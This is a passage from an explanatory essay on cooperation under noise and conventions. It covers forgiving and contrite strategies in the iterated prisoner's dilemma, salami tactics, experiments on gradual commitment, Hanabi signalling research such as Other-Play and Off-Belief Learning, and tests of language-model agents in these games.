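From then on, each robot punishes the other for its last punishment. They average 2.5 points a shift instead of 3, although neither intended a conflict. Only another error can end the pattern. If A mistakes B's defection on shift 2 for cooperation, both cooperate again. If B instead misreads A's cooperation a second time, both defect until one of them makes another mistake.

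Let ε be the chance of misreading a move and p the chance that a robot cooperates on a given shift. Its partner cooperates on the next shift after correctly reading a cooperative move or misreading a defection, so the partner's chance of cooperating is

p′ = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

The chance of cooperation stops changing when p′ equals p, which for any ε above zero happens at p = 1/2. All four combinations of moves are then equally common, and each robot averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points. A lower error rate only delays the decline. If the robots misread 1% of moves, the chance of cooperation falls to 75% after 34 shifts. If they misread 0.1%, it takes 346 shifts.

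The calculation assumes that the robots are as likely to overlook a defection as to imagine one. If B sometimes sees bins that aren't there but neither robot ever overlooks real ones, the errors all lead toward defection and cooperation eventually dies out.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat does drastically worse with even the slightest noise. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a similarly abrupt effect in a model of evolving populations. Repetition strongly favoured cooperation when agents followed fixed rules based on their partner's last move and made no mistakes, but any errors removed this advantage. If the rules involved some chance, the advantage shrank gradually as errors became more common.

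### Generosity and contrition

One way to add chance is *generous tit-for-tat*, which always returns cooperation but forgives a defection with some probability q. If q is one third, a misreading leads to retaliation two times in three, and each retaliation leads to another with the same probability, so a misreading causes two defections on average. Two robots using this strategy cooperate 98% of the time if they misread 1% of moves, and 92% if they misread 5%. If only one of them is forgiving, they still cooperate about 96% of the time at the 1% rate.

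But a partner that knows it will often be forgiven may defect on purpose. Suppose A defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 points on that shift, by getting 5 instead of 3. On the next shift, B retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs A 3 points. The defection doesn't pay as long as

3 · (1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1/3

A could also defect every time, getting 5 points when B forgives and 1 when B doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4q. This doesn't beat the 3 points from steady cooperation if q is at most one half. The first limit, one third, is stricter, so with these payoffs B can safely forgive at most a third of defections.

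This assumes that errors are rare and that A cares about the next shift as much as this one. If there is a 10% chance each time that the robots won't meet again, A's expected punishment shrinks and the limit falls to about 26%.

Forgiveness lowers B's score against a partner that always defects. Strict tit-for-tat loses once, and then both sides get 1 point a shift. With q at one third, B averages 0.67 points a shift and the defector averages 2.33. The defector would still do better by cooperating, so B's forgiveness benefits only a defector that doesn't work this out or one that plans to leave soon.

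B could instead wait for two defections in a row before retaliating, a rule called tit-for-two-tats. Isolated misreadings would then do no harm, but A could defect on every second shift without being punished. A would average 4 points and leave B with 1.5. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) proposes a fixed rule meant to correct errors without allowing this kind of repeated exploitation.

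Under *contrite* tit-for-tat, an agent that has defected by mistake restores cooperation by accepting one punishment without retaliating. If A forgets a bin, B retaliates on the next shift while A cooperates, and both cooperate on the shift after that.

This works only if A knows that it made a mistake. When B mistakes a shadow for a bin, A has nothing to be contrite about. It sees B defect for no reason and retaliates. B thinks its defection was justified, so it sees A's retaliation as a fresh offence. The two end up in the same alternating pattern as before. Generosity can end the retaliation even when the robots disagree about who started it.

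The better remedy also depends on the other players. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* considers random errors in carrying out a choice, which an agent can notice in itself. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more quickly against players that had.

The same work considers Pavlov, or *win-stay-lose-shift*, a rule that repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. After B's misreading, B defects once while A cooperates, then both defect once, and then both cooperate again. But a partner that always defects would alternate between 5 points and 1 point, averaging 3. Cooperating earns the same average, so with these payoffs the rule barely discourages exploitation.

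It also fails if the partners take turns instead of moving at the same time. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) compared 26 simple strategies in such a game. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 3, and players made the wrong move 5% of the time. The strategy that did best overall, Forgiver, defects once after its partner defects and then cooperates again, even if the partner has defected a second time. The table gives average scores over 100 moves each.

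| Strategy | With a copy of itself | Against a constant defector | What the defector scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 105 | 5 | 25 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 107 | −35 | 145 |
| Forgiver | 175 | −36 | 148 |
| Always cooperate | 190 | −80 | 280 |

A defector scores less against Forgiver than Forgiver scores against a copy of itself, so defectors can't spread among forgivers. They can spread among unconditional cooperators, because a defector scores 280 against a cooperator, while cooperators score 190 with each other. Tit-for-tat protects itself best, but when it plays a copy of itself, it earns little more than half of what it could.

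Zagorsky and colleagues then let the better-scoring strategies multiply, starting from 10,000 random mixtures. In 77% of cases, the population ended up as a cooperative mixture that was about 83% Forgiver. Forgiveness was less successful when cooperation was less valuable. When the benefit of cooperating fell from 3 to 2, this kind of outcome occurred in only 33% of cases. In most of the others, the winner was Grim, which cooperates until it sees one defection and then always defects.

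### Giving slightly less

Many dealings allow partial cooperation. A may clear nine of its ten bins from the aisle, and B then has to decide why A left the tenth. A may have run out of time, it may be checking whether B keeps count, or it may have decided to do a tenth less work from now on.

B can't tell from a single shift which of these is true, but it may be able to tell from A's later behaviour. After an accident, A should go back to clearing all ten bins. If A is probing, its next move should depend on B's response, with two bins left if B lets the first one pass and none if B complains. If A is cheating, it will probably keep leaving as many as B tolerates. B loses little by ignoring the first shortfall to find out, as long as it remembers it.

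Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, study the same question in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with errors. Their program looks for regular patterns in its partner's past moves. It treats a move that breaks the pattern as a probable accident unless the partner keeps making it.

Matching a partner's contribution exactly is a poor policy when contributions can vary. If each robot always clears as many bins as it thinks its partner did on the previous shift, one miscount can leave them alternating, with one clearing nine and the other ten, until another miscount brings them both back to ten. At full cooperation, errors can only lower contributions, because neither robot can clear more than ten bins. Contributions fall faster if the robots deliberately do less than their partners. If each clears 5% less than its partner did on the previous shift, contributions halve in about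 14 shifts.

People's contributions often fall in a similar way. In a *public goods game*, members of a group choose how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, though each would personally gain by paying nothing. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) note in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* that payments in these experiments typically start at a moderate level and decline over the rounds. One explanation is that people who learn they have paid more than average cut back, while the others keep paying the same amount.

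An agent can counter the decline by giving a little more than it received. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* studies a game in which contributions vary in size. It finds that, in a model with a limited set of strategies, a generous strategy earns the maximum possible payoff against others playing the same way. This generosity keeps cooperation high for a time, but uncooperative strategies can always invade eventually, whether or not agents make errors.

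### Salami tactics

An agent can also exploit a partner's tolerance by taking a little at a time. The economist Thomas Schelling described such *salami tactics* in the 1960s, using the example of a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, stands up, wades about without going deeper, and then goes a little deeper. The parent sees no clear difference between each step and the one just allowed, and ends up calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

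The tactic can work even when the victim notices every step. Suppose A moves its bins 5 cm farther into the aisle every week, and B measures this perfectly. Each strip of floor is worth 1 point to B, and B would have to give up 5 points to stop A by blocking the aisle for a day. If B considers only the latest strip, it will never respond, and after 20 weeks it will have lost 20 points to avoid losing 5.

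B should respond at once if it expects A to take at least six more strips. So the decision depends on A's intention, and A has an incentive to make each strip look like the final one. Threatening A doesn't solve the problem, because A can see that B would lose more by carrying out the threat than by giving up another 5 cm.

B can make the threat more believable by drawing a clear line in advance. For example, it might announce that it will block the aisle as soon as A's bins cross a yellow stripe half a metre in. B then has more than 5 cm to lose at the stripe, because if it gives way there, A and any other robot that heard the announcement will expect it to give way later. A also can no longer claim that it didn't know which step would be too far.

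Both sides have to be able to recognise the line without argument. Schelling's example was poison gas in war. "No gas" is a simple limit, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. A yellow stripe is a better limit than "about half a metre" for the same reason.

Drawing a line has two drawbacks. A may infer that everything short of the stripe is allowed, so B may lose that half metre sooner than it otherwise would. And if one of A's bins slides over the stripe by accident, B must either punish an innocent partner or weaken its own threat. B can reduce the second problem by giving A a few minutes to move the bin back before responding.

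B could avoid both problems by taking 5 cm back each time A takes 5 cm, if it has a response that small. A would then gain nothing from any strip. But B would also retaliate for every accident, which is how tit-for-tat players get into feuds.

### Starting small to build trust

Small steps can also help partners who would both like to cooperate but don't trust each other. As Kurzban and colleagues recount, Schelling wrote in 1960 about two people who would each give a large sum to the Red Cross if the other did too, but neither wants to go first. If they take turns giving small amounts, with the second person matching the first each time, neither ever risks more than the latest instalment.

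Biologists turned a similar idea into a strategy called *raise-the-stakes* in 1998. An agent using it offers a small amount on first meeting and invests more if the partner matches it. In their model, the strategy could spread through a population of agents that gave nothing, and cheats could not exploit it effectively because a partner that returned nothing got only the small first offer.

People do something similar. In an experiment reported in *The development of cooperative relationships*, participants chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled every gift. Gifts grew over the rounds, whether the partner was another participant choosing freely or a stooge who always gave back the same amount. Participants also strongly tended to follow their partner in raising or lowering their gifts.

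The risk with starting small is that a dishonest partner may behave well until the stakes are worth stealing. Suppose a cheat gets s points by cooperating at stake s, or 2s by cheating, after which the other partner ends the relationship. It values the next round at 40% of this one. If the next stake is s′, then cheating at once is better than waiting one round if

2s > s + 0.4 · 2s′, or s′ < 1.25s

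If the stake rises by less than 25% a round, this cheat reveals itself in the first round, when the stake is smallest. If the stake rises faster, the cheat waits. The safe rate depends on how patient the cheat is, which its partner usually doesn't know. The economist Joel Watson (1999, 2002) analysed relationships that either partner can end alone, and showed that starting small and building up can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither partner gains by departing from it.

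### Experiments on gradual commitment

Kurzban and colleagues tested Schelling's idea on students at the University of Arizona. In groups of five, each student received 50 tokens a round for ten rounds. Students got one point for each token they kept, and every member of the group got a third of a point for each token put into the group account. Each student would get 50 points a round if everyone kept everything and about 83 if everyone put everything in.

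Each round lasted 90 seconds, during which students could change their payments and see what others were paying. Students in some groups could raise or lower their payments, while those in other groups could only raise them, so every token they added was a small commitment they couldn't take back.

In the first experiment, with five groups of each kind, everyone saw all five payments. Average payments did not differ significantly, but they fell over the ten rounds when students could take tokens back and stayed fairly steady when they couldn't.

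Some participants who could take tokens back contributed large amounts early in a round, then withdrew them in the last few seconds. Kurzban and colleagues think these participants were trying to persuade others to contribute. A contribution committed participants to very little if they could withdraw it.

In a second experiment, with 20 groups, students saw only the highest or only the lowest payment in their group. Payments rose over the rounds only when students saw the lowest payment and couldn't take tokens back. These students knew that everyone had committed at least that amount. In the successful groups, students kept their own payments about one token above the minimum, and the minimum rose step by step.

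Only three of the five groups in this version succeeded, paying between 60% and 100% in the later rounds. In the other two, payments fell below 10%. One person who pays nothing keeps the minimum at zero, and everyone else can see this. A student in one of the failed groups paid nothing in seven of the ten rounds and later explained that this was the dominant strategy. The experiment shows that irrevocable small steps can build cooperation, but five groups are too few to give more than a rough idea of how often they will.

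In July 2010, economists in Beijing tested gradual steps in a game with no temptation to cheat. They put 256 people, mostly students, into groups of four. In each period, everyone had 20 points and chose whether to pay in a set amount, the stake. If all four paid, each got the stake back plus the same again. If anyone held back, those who had paid lost their stake. Participants learned only whether all four had paid.

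At a stake of 14, a player should pay only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that all three of the others will. If the three decide independently, each must be about 79% likely to pay, since 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about one half. The same calculation applies at a stake of 2, but people expect others to be less cautious when the stake is small. In the first period, more than 90% of people paid a stake of 2, and about 60% paid a stake of 14.

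The groups differed in the first six periods, but all of them faced the high stake from the seventh to the twelfth. The table shows the share of groups in which all four members paid.

| Stakes in periods 1 to 6 | Period 7 | Period 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 throughout, then a jump to 14 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Rising from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

Success at a stake of 2 did not carry over well to a stake of 14. About 70% of the groups that stayed at 2 were succeeding before the jump, and about half of those failed immediately afterwards. Groups that fail rarely recover, because nobody learns how close they came. Raising the stake slowly avoids a moment at which one nervous member makes the whole group fail. Each condition had 18 groups. A gradual rise clearly did better than starting at 14, but its advantage over the sudden jump fell just short of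 the usual significance level (p = 0.06).

The trust soon faded after the economists reshuffled everyone into new groups. In the first period, 86% of those who had experienced gradual stakes paid, compared with 74% of the others. By the second period, the difference had disappeared because their new group members had learned different expectations.

Gradual steps work less well when someone can profit by cheating. In another experiment, people played the prisoner's dilemma twice, and the researchers varied how much of the total stake came in the second game. Pairs did best when they started small, but cooperation was still low in whichever game had the high stake. Offerman and van der Veen (2013) found that, after cooperation on a public good had failed, a large subsidy for contributing worked better if it came all at once than if it grew gradually. A slow improvement may give people too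 little reason to change their minds about each other.

It is also unclear why gradual contributions help. In one public goods experiment, people gave more when they could contribute in several instalments than when they had to give all at once, even when they couldn't respond to what others had done. Matching each other's small steps therefore doesn't seem to explain the increase in that experiment.

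### Language-model agents in repeated games

A limited search of preprints since mid-2025 found no test of how language-model agents handle misread or mistaken moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Several experiments vary the stakes or the agents' memory, so they are partly relevant.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with all payoffs scaled up or down. Mistral Large defected more when the stakes were higher, while GPT-4o defected less. In Vietnamese, both models strongly favoured defection even when the experimenters had given the two agents cooperative personalities. Because the paper compares separate games with different stakes, it doesn't show what happens when the stake rises during a game. But the results suggest that a model's behaviour at a low stake may be a poor guide to its behaviour at a high one, and could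 lead an observer to expect either too much cooperation or too little.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated almost 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning first, whatever the length of the history. This could be unconditional cooperation or tit-for-tat, because the two strategies produce the same moves until somebody defects. Changing a few cooperative moves to defections would distinguish them, since only a model playing tit-for-tat would retaliate.

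In another of the four dilemmas in *The Memory Curse*, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% with one round of history, 99.3% with three and 0% with five. With 80 rounds it averaged 67%, but the standard deviation was 47 points, about what two runs near 100% and one near zero would give. The paper attributes such swings to unstable behaviour that depends on the random seed, not to systematic retaliation. A partner that inferred intent from one of those collapses would be misinterpreting random variation.

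*From Apology to Action* (2026) comes closest to studying contrition. It examines when agents in a prisoner's dilemma apologise, whether they then cooperate and how their opponents respond. Both agents in each pair use the same model. The scenarios are separate trials rather than rounds in a continuing game, so the design can't show whether an apology stops a feud from restarting several rounds later.

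A fuller test could compare agents' behavior with the arithmetic for tit-for-tat. An experimenter could flip 5% of the moves that each agent sees and let pairs play several hundred rounds. Strict retaliators would fall to about 50% cooperation, and agents that forgive a third of defections would stay near 92%. Unconditional cooperators would stay at 100%, so the experimenter would also need to pair each model with a constant defector to see how much it loses by tolerating defection. The pairs should include models from different makers, since two copies of a model may forgive each other when another model wouldn't.

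### When a small step is informative

How much an observer can learn from a small concession depends on who else would have made it. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* reports that when volunteers played a single prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 yen, 40 cooperated fully and 151 did not cooperate at all. The same people had also made choices at a low, a medium and a high stake.

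At the low stake, the cooperators had cooperated 90% of the time and the refusers 71.5%, so cooperators were only 1.26 times as likely as refusers to make a cooperative move. At the high stake, the rates were 82.5% and 24.5%, a ratio of 3.4. Someone picked at random from these two groups has a 21% chance of being a cooperator. Seeing them cooperate once raises that chance to 25% at the low stake and 47% at the high stake.

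If A wants B's trust, clearing one extra bin won't help much, because a robot that meant to cheat later would do the same. B learns more from A's cooperation as the stakes approach the level at which a cheat would defect, and more still if A can't take the cooperation back.

A small encroachment is hard to interpret because honest robots also put bins in the wrong place. But honest errors should go both ways. If A's bins are as likely to end up 5 cm too far out as 5 cm too far in, ten inward slips in a row would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. A clever encroacher could disguise the pattern by moving back now and then, as the wading child does, so B should track the net distance from the original position.

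A worn wheel could still cause the same steady drift without any intent on A's part. B can find out more by telling A about the drift, which gives an honest robot a reason to correct its position. If A can correct it and the bins move another 5 cm the following week, that step is much stronger evidence about A's intentions than the ten before it.

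## Conventions that give an action meaning beyond its visible effect

When A pushes its bins into the aisle, B loses floor space whatever it thinks A meant. Other actions matter only because of how a partner interprets them, such as the short pause that A and B might use to mean "right-hand shelf". The pause moves nothing, but B can use it to choose a shelf at once. A robot that used the same pause to mean the left-hand shelf would go to the wrong place.

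Researchers often study such conventions with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to lay out every colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, up to 25.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and identifies every matching card in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and each discard restores one. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when none are left. The official score is then zero, though some studies let the team keep its points.

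### What one hint can convey

Suppose nobody has played a card yet, so only 1s will fit. A points to one of B's cards and says "green", and A's own hand contains no green cards. Taken literally, the hint means that this card is green and B's other four are not. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so B would have a 30% chance of playing the card successfully.

But A could have given a different hint, or none. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a convention of naming a card's colour only if the card is playable. If A and B share that convention, "green" also means "you can play this", and B's chance of success rises to 100%. A looser habit also helps. If A is nine times as likely to give this hint when the card is playable as when it isn't, Bayes' rule turns odds of 3 to 7 into 27 to 7, and B's chance is 79%.

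Conventions can build on each other. Once two players, A and B, both expect B to play a card that A has hinted is playable, B can signal that something else is more urgent by not playing it.

### Private codes

In self-play, two copies of an agent earn points by understanding each other, whichever code they use. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

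Conventions in the card game Hanabi can be arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play its leftmost card. This saves hints, but a partner who doesn't know the convention would think the hint only identified its blue cards.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with a self-play method called SAD, varying only the random starting point and some details of the neural network. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pairing, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

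A simpler game from the Off-Belief Learning study shows when a private code is worth using. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet.

Agents trained in self-play used the light as a signal, but some runs settled on "on" for dog and others on "on" for cat, so pairs from separate runs scored 10 about half the time and −10 the rest. Removing the barrier instead earns 5 points with any sensible partner. If p is the chance that Bob shares Alice's code, using the light earns 20p − 10 points on average, which beats removing the barrier only if p is above 75%.

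### Two ways to remove private codes

Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In Hanabi, swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged. During training, each agent therefore sees the colours in its own random arrangement, so what one agent sees as blue may be red to its partner. A rule such as "blue means play your leftmost card" then stops working, and the agent has to find a strategy that survives any relabelling. Formally, it looks for the policy π that maximises

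E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where J is the team's expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling.

In the paper's example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, which a separately trained partner matches one time in nine, so the pair averages 0.11 points. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that both can single out.

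In Hanabi, Other-Play raised SAD's average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agents to predict whether their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play, and using both raised it to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

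Other-Play removes codes that give one colour a meaning the other colours don't have, but not codes that treat all colours alike. For example, one agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The designer also has to tell the program which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and finding them is a hard computational problem, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Two Other-Play strategies can also be equally good but incompatible, so *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* adds a rule for breaking ties.

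*Off-Belief Learning* (OBL) removes more of this conventional meaning. At its first level, an agent interprets every past move as if its partner had chosen it at random, but expects its partner to play sensibly from then on. A random player is no more likely to say "green" when the green card is playable, so the hint conveys only the colour. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act on the facts. In the pet game, the OBL agent gives up points to remove the barrier. Agents trained to expect Bob to guess at random had no reason to inform him, so they quit for 1 point instead.

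At level 2, the agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, at level 3 as if a level-2 agent had, and so on. This reintroduces conventions, but because each level follows from the one below, separate training runs should develop the same conventions. The table gives average scores in two-player games. The human-like agent learned by imitating records of people's games.

| Agent | With itself | With a separate run | With a human-like agent |
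|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents had different networks, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others. The level 1 score is what a team can reach using literal content alone. Conventions add about three points, and level 4 agents gain nearly all of these with conventions that agents from a separate training run can also interpret.

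Partners from separate training runs are still somewhat familiar, because they come from the same training method. With less familiar partners, interpreting more deeply helped in some cases and hurt in others. With the human-like agent, most of the improvement came by level 2. With an agent that used number hints to mean "play this", OBL's score fell from 16.0 at level 2 to 14.5 at level 4. With one that used colour hints that way, it rose from 18.7 to 21.8.

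Another remedy is *k-level reasoning*, in which each level learns to play well with the level below. Hu and colleagues tried it in their 2020 study without getting good cross-play scores, but Cui and colleagues later got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

### Measuring the convention gap

Scores show whether partners work well together, but not whether they are using more than the literal content of their hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari propose a way to check this in *The Convention Gap* (September 2026). For each card played, they calculate the probability that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed.

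In their worked example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only the red 2 and the blue 4 will fit. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, 3 and 4 and the blue 3 in the partner's hand or the discard pile. That leaves these unseen copies:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
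| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Three of the eight possible cards will fit (the red 2 and both blue 4s), so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. This count works because the player drew its other cards after the hints and knows nothing about them. If plays like this failed only 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

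- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal information they produce. A partner could meet this condition by picking one of the player's cards at random and tossing a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its number.
- The player uses only what has happened in the game, not an outside source such as a chat.

Under these conditions, every deal that fits what the player has seen was equally likely to produce the partner's moves, so counting unseen cards gives the correct probability of failure. A reckless player will fail more often than a careful one, but no more often than the count predicts.

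The researchers checked this by simulating partners that met the conditions, and the gap was −0.01 points over about 2.06 million plays. Even a partner that chose at random among all legal hints produced gaps of up to 0.53 points, because the number of legal hints depends on the player's hand.

They then applied the measure to records of people's games and to simulated games. In the table, the gaps come from unrounded figures.

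| Who played the cards | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based AI pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| OBL level 1 pairs | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| OBL level 2 pairs | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| OBL level 3 pairs | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| OBL level 4 pairs | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
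| OBL level 5 pairs | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The 425 games between people came from hanab.live, a website whose community publishes its own conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. The 2,040 games between people and AI came from a 2017 study. Two of its 228 participants made more than half of the human plays, but the gap is still 14.6 points when every participant is weighted equally.

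The OBL results are consistent with how those agents learned. Higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier when judged by literal content alone, yet they failed less often than the level 1 agent. Each level's figure comes from only one trained agent.

The games between people also provide more direct evidence that players used more than the literal content of hints. On each turn when someone played a card, the researchers identified the card in that player's hand that looked safest on literal content. Those cards would have failed 15.6% of the time. The cards people actually played looked 4.4 points riskier by the same measure but failed only 5.3% of the time. People also tended to play cards that a partner had recently hinted at.

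How much people gained from a hint depended on how their AI partner chose it. A program called Outer gave hints that added new information. Intentional chose hints to get the person to take a particular action, and Full did the same but also interpreted the person's hints as instructions. The cards people played looked about equally risky with all three (38 to 41%), but 34.4% actually failed with Outer, 17.6% with Intentional and 14.4% with Full. For all 22 participants who had played at least three games with both Outer and Full, the gap between apparent risk and actual failure rate was larger with Full.

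Outer's hints gave slightly more literal information, ruling out 39% of the possible cards on average, against about 36% for the other two. But they were the least useful to people deciding what to play. When people played a card straight after a hint from Outer, the play failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for the others.

### Other explanations for a gap

A positive gap doesn't prove that the partners share a convention. In one of Fukushima and colleagues' simulations, a program that tended to hint playable cards played with one that always played the newest card its partner had just hinted at. The gap was +15.5 points, although the programs had neither learned nor agreed on a code together. A person might also play this way after noticing a partner's habits. To distinguish this from a shared convention, researchers would have to change a player's partner and see how the player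 responds.

Players on hanab.live may also have had information from outside the game, which would violate the third condition. They differ from the people in the 2017 study too, so the difference between 26.2 and 16.4 points may not be due only to their partners.

A larger gap doesn't mean better play either. Full had a gap of +16.9 points on its own plays, but 15.4% of them failed. Intentional almost never played a card unless the hints guaranteed that it would fit, so it had a gap of zero and almost never failed. Under the official scoring rule, games with Full averaged 7.2 points and games with Intentional averaged 12.1, partly because teams with Full lost all their lives far more often.

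A gap near zero is just as hard to interpret. The rule-based pairs had one mostly because 82% of their plays were cards that the literal content of hints guaranteed would fit. Such a play cannot fail, so its gap is zero however much the partner's hint conveyed. On the remaining plays, the gap was −3.5 points, mainly because one deliberately poor program played cards with as little as a 25% chance of success. For the same kind of play, the gap was +45.2 points when people played with people and +25.2 points when they played with AI partners.

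Opposite gaps can also cancel out in the overall figure. When OBL level 1 played with level 5, the gap on level 1's plays was only +0.1 overall, but it was −19.5 on cards with no hint and +2.5 on cards with one hint. If a partner tends to hint playable cards, the cards it doesn't hint are less likely to be playable than expected from a count. This may also explain why people with AI partners had a gap of −12.2 on unhinted cards.

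Between people, the gap on unhinted cards was +46.2. A convention about which unhinted card to play, such as the newest, could produce this gap. But unhinted cards made up only 5% of plays, and hints about other cards had usually ruled out some of what they could be.

### Language models at Hanabi

In an appendix, Fukushima and colleagues paired a new version of Full with three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-A3B. They ran the two smaller models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each pairing played 50 games, and the runs finished in April 2026. The last column shows how many of the model's plays were certain to succeed, judging by literal content.

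| Language model | Gap on Full's plays | Gap on the model's plays | Model's certain plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +24.7 | +1.3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +29.8 | −1.4 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, step by step | +37.8 | −0.2 | 97% |
| Qwen3.6-A3B | +11.8 | +5.8 | 82% |
| Qwen3.6-A3B, step by step | +13.0 | +1.9 | 86% |

Full failed much less often than would be expected from the literal content of the models' hints, so it evidently got more information from their choice of hints than from the literal content alone. The models may simply have hinted playable cards. The models' own failure rates were close to what the literal content of Full's hints would suggest, but this doesn't show that they took those hints literally, because most of them rarely played a card they weren't sure of.

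The exception was GPT-5.4-mini without step-by-step reasoning, which played 56 uncertain cards. Going by literal content alone, 72% of them would be expected to fail, and 77% did. The model showed no sign of getting anything extra from Full's hints on those plays, but the sample is small. Qwen's gap of +5.8 is based on only 17 uncertain plays. Most games also stopped at the 30-round limit with cards left in the deck. The 50 games were not independent, because each model carried notes from one game to the next.

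Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on complete games in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. They tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. The strongest models, including OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok-3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points.

Models trained to reason at length before answering generally scored above 13 out of 25, and the others scored below 10. According to the paper, the best models scored about 15 overall, though some reached 18 at certain team sizes when the prompt listed what each card could be. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23.

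Part of the shortfall comes from difficulty keeping track of the game rather than from misreading partners. When the models had to work out and record what each card could be, instead of being given a list, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower. Even with the list, the best models stayed well below the 23 points or more that specialised programs can reach when playing with copies of themselves.

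Ramesh and colleagues also tested cross-play by putting one Grok-3-mini into teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. When models kept their own records, all-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9 and all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, unlike the SAD agents, whose scores collapsed when they played with strangers. One likely reason is that these models had not practised Hanabi together for millions of moves, so they had no private code that a new partner wouldn't know. Ramesh and colleagues call this result preliminary because it covers only one pair of models.

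Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then became cautious, while Grok-3-mini avoided losing lives throughout. A partner that expected one of these habits could misjudge a play by a model with the other.

Habits can also spread through training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini. Afterwards, it reliably hinted 1s early in the game and played the 1s that others hinted, which it had rarely done before.

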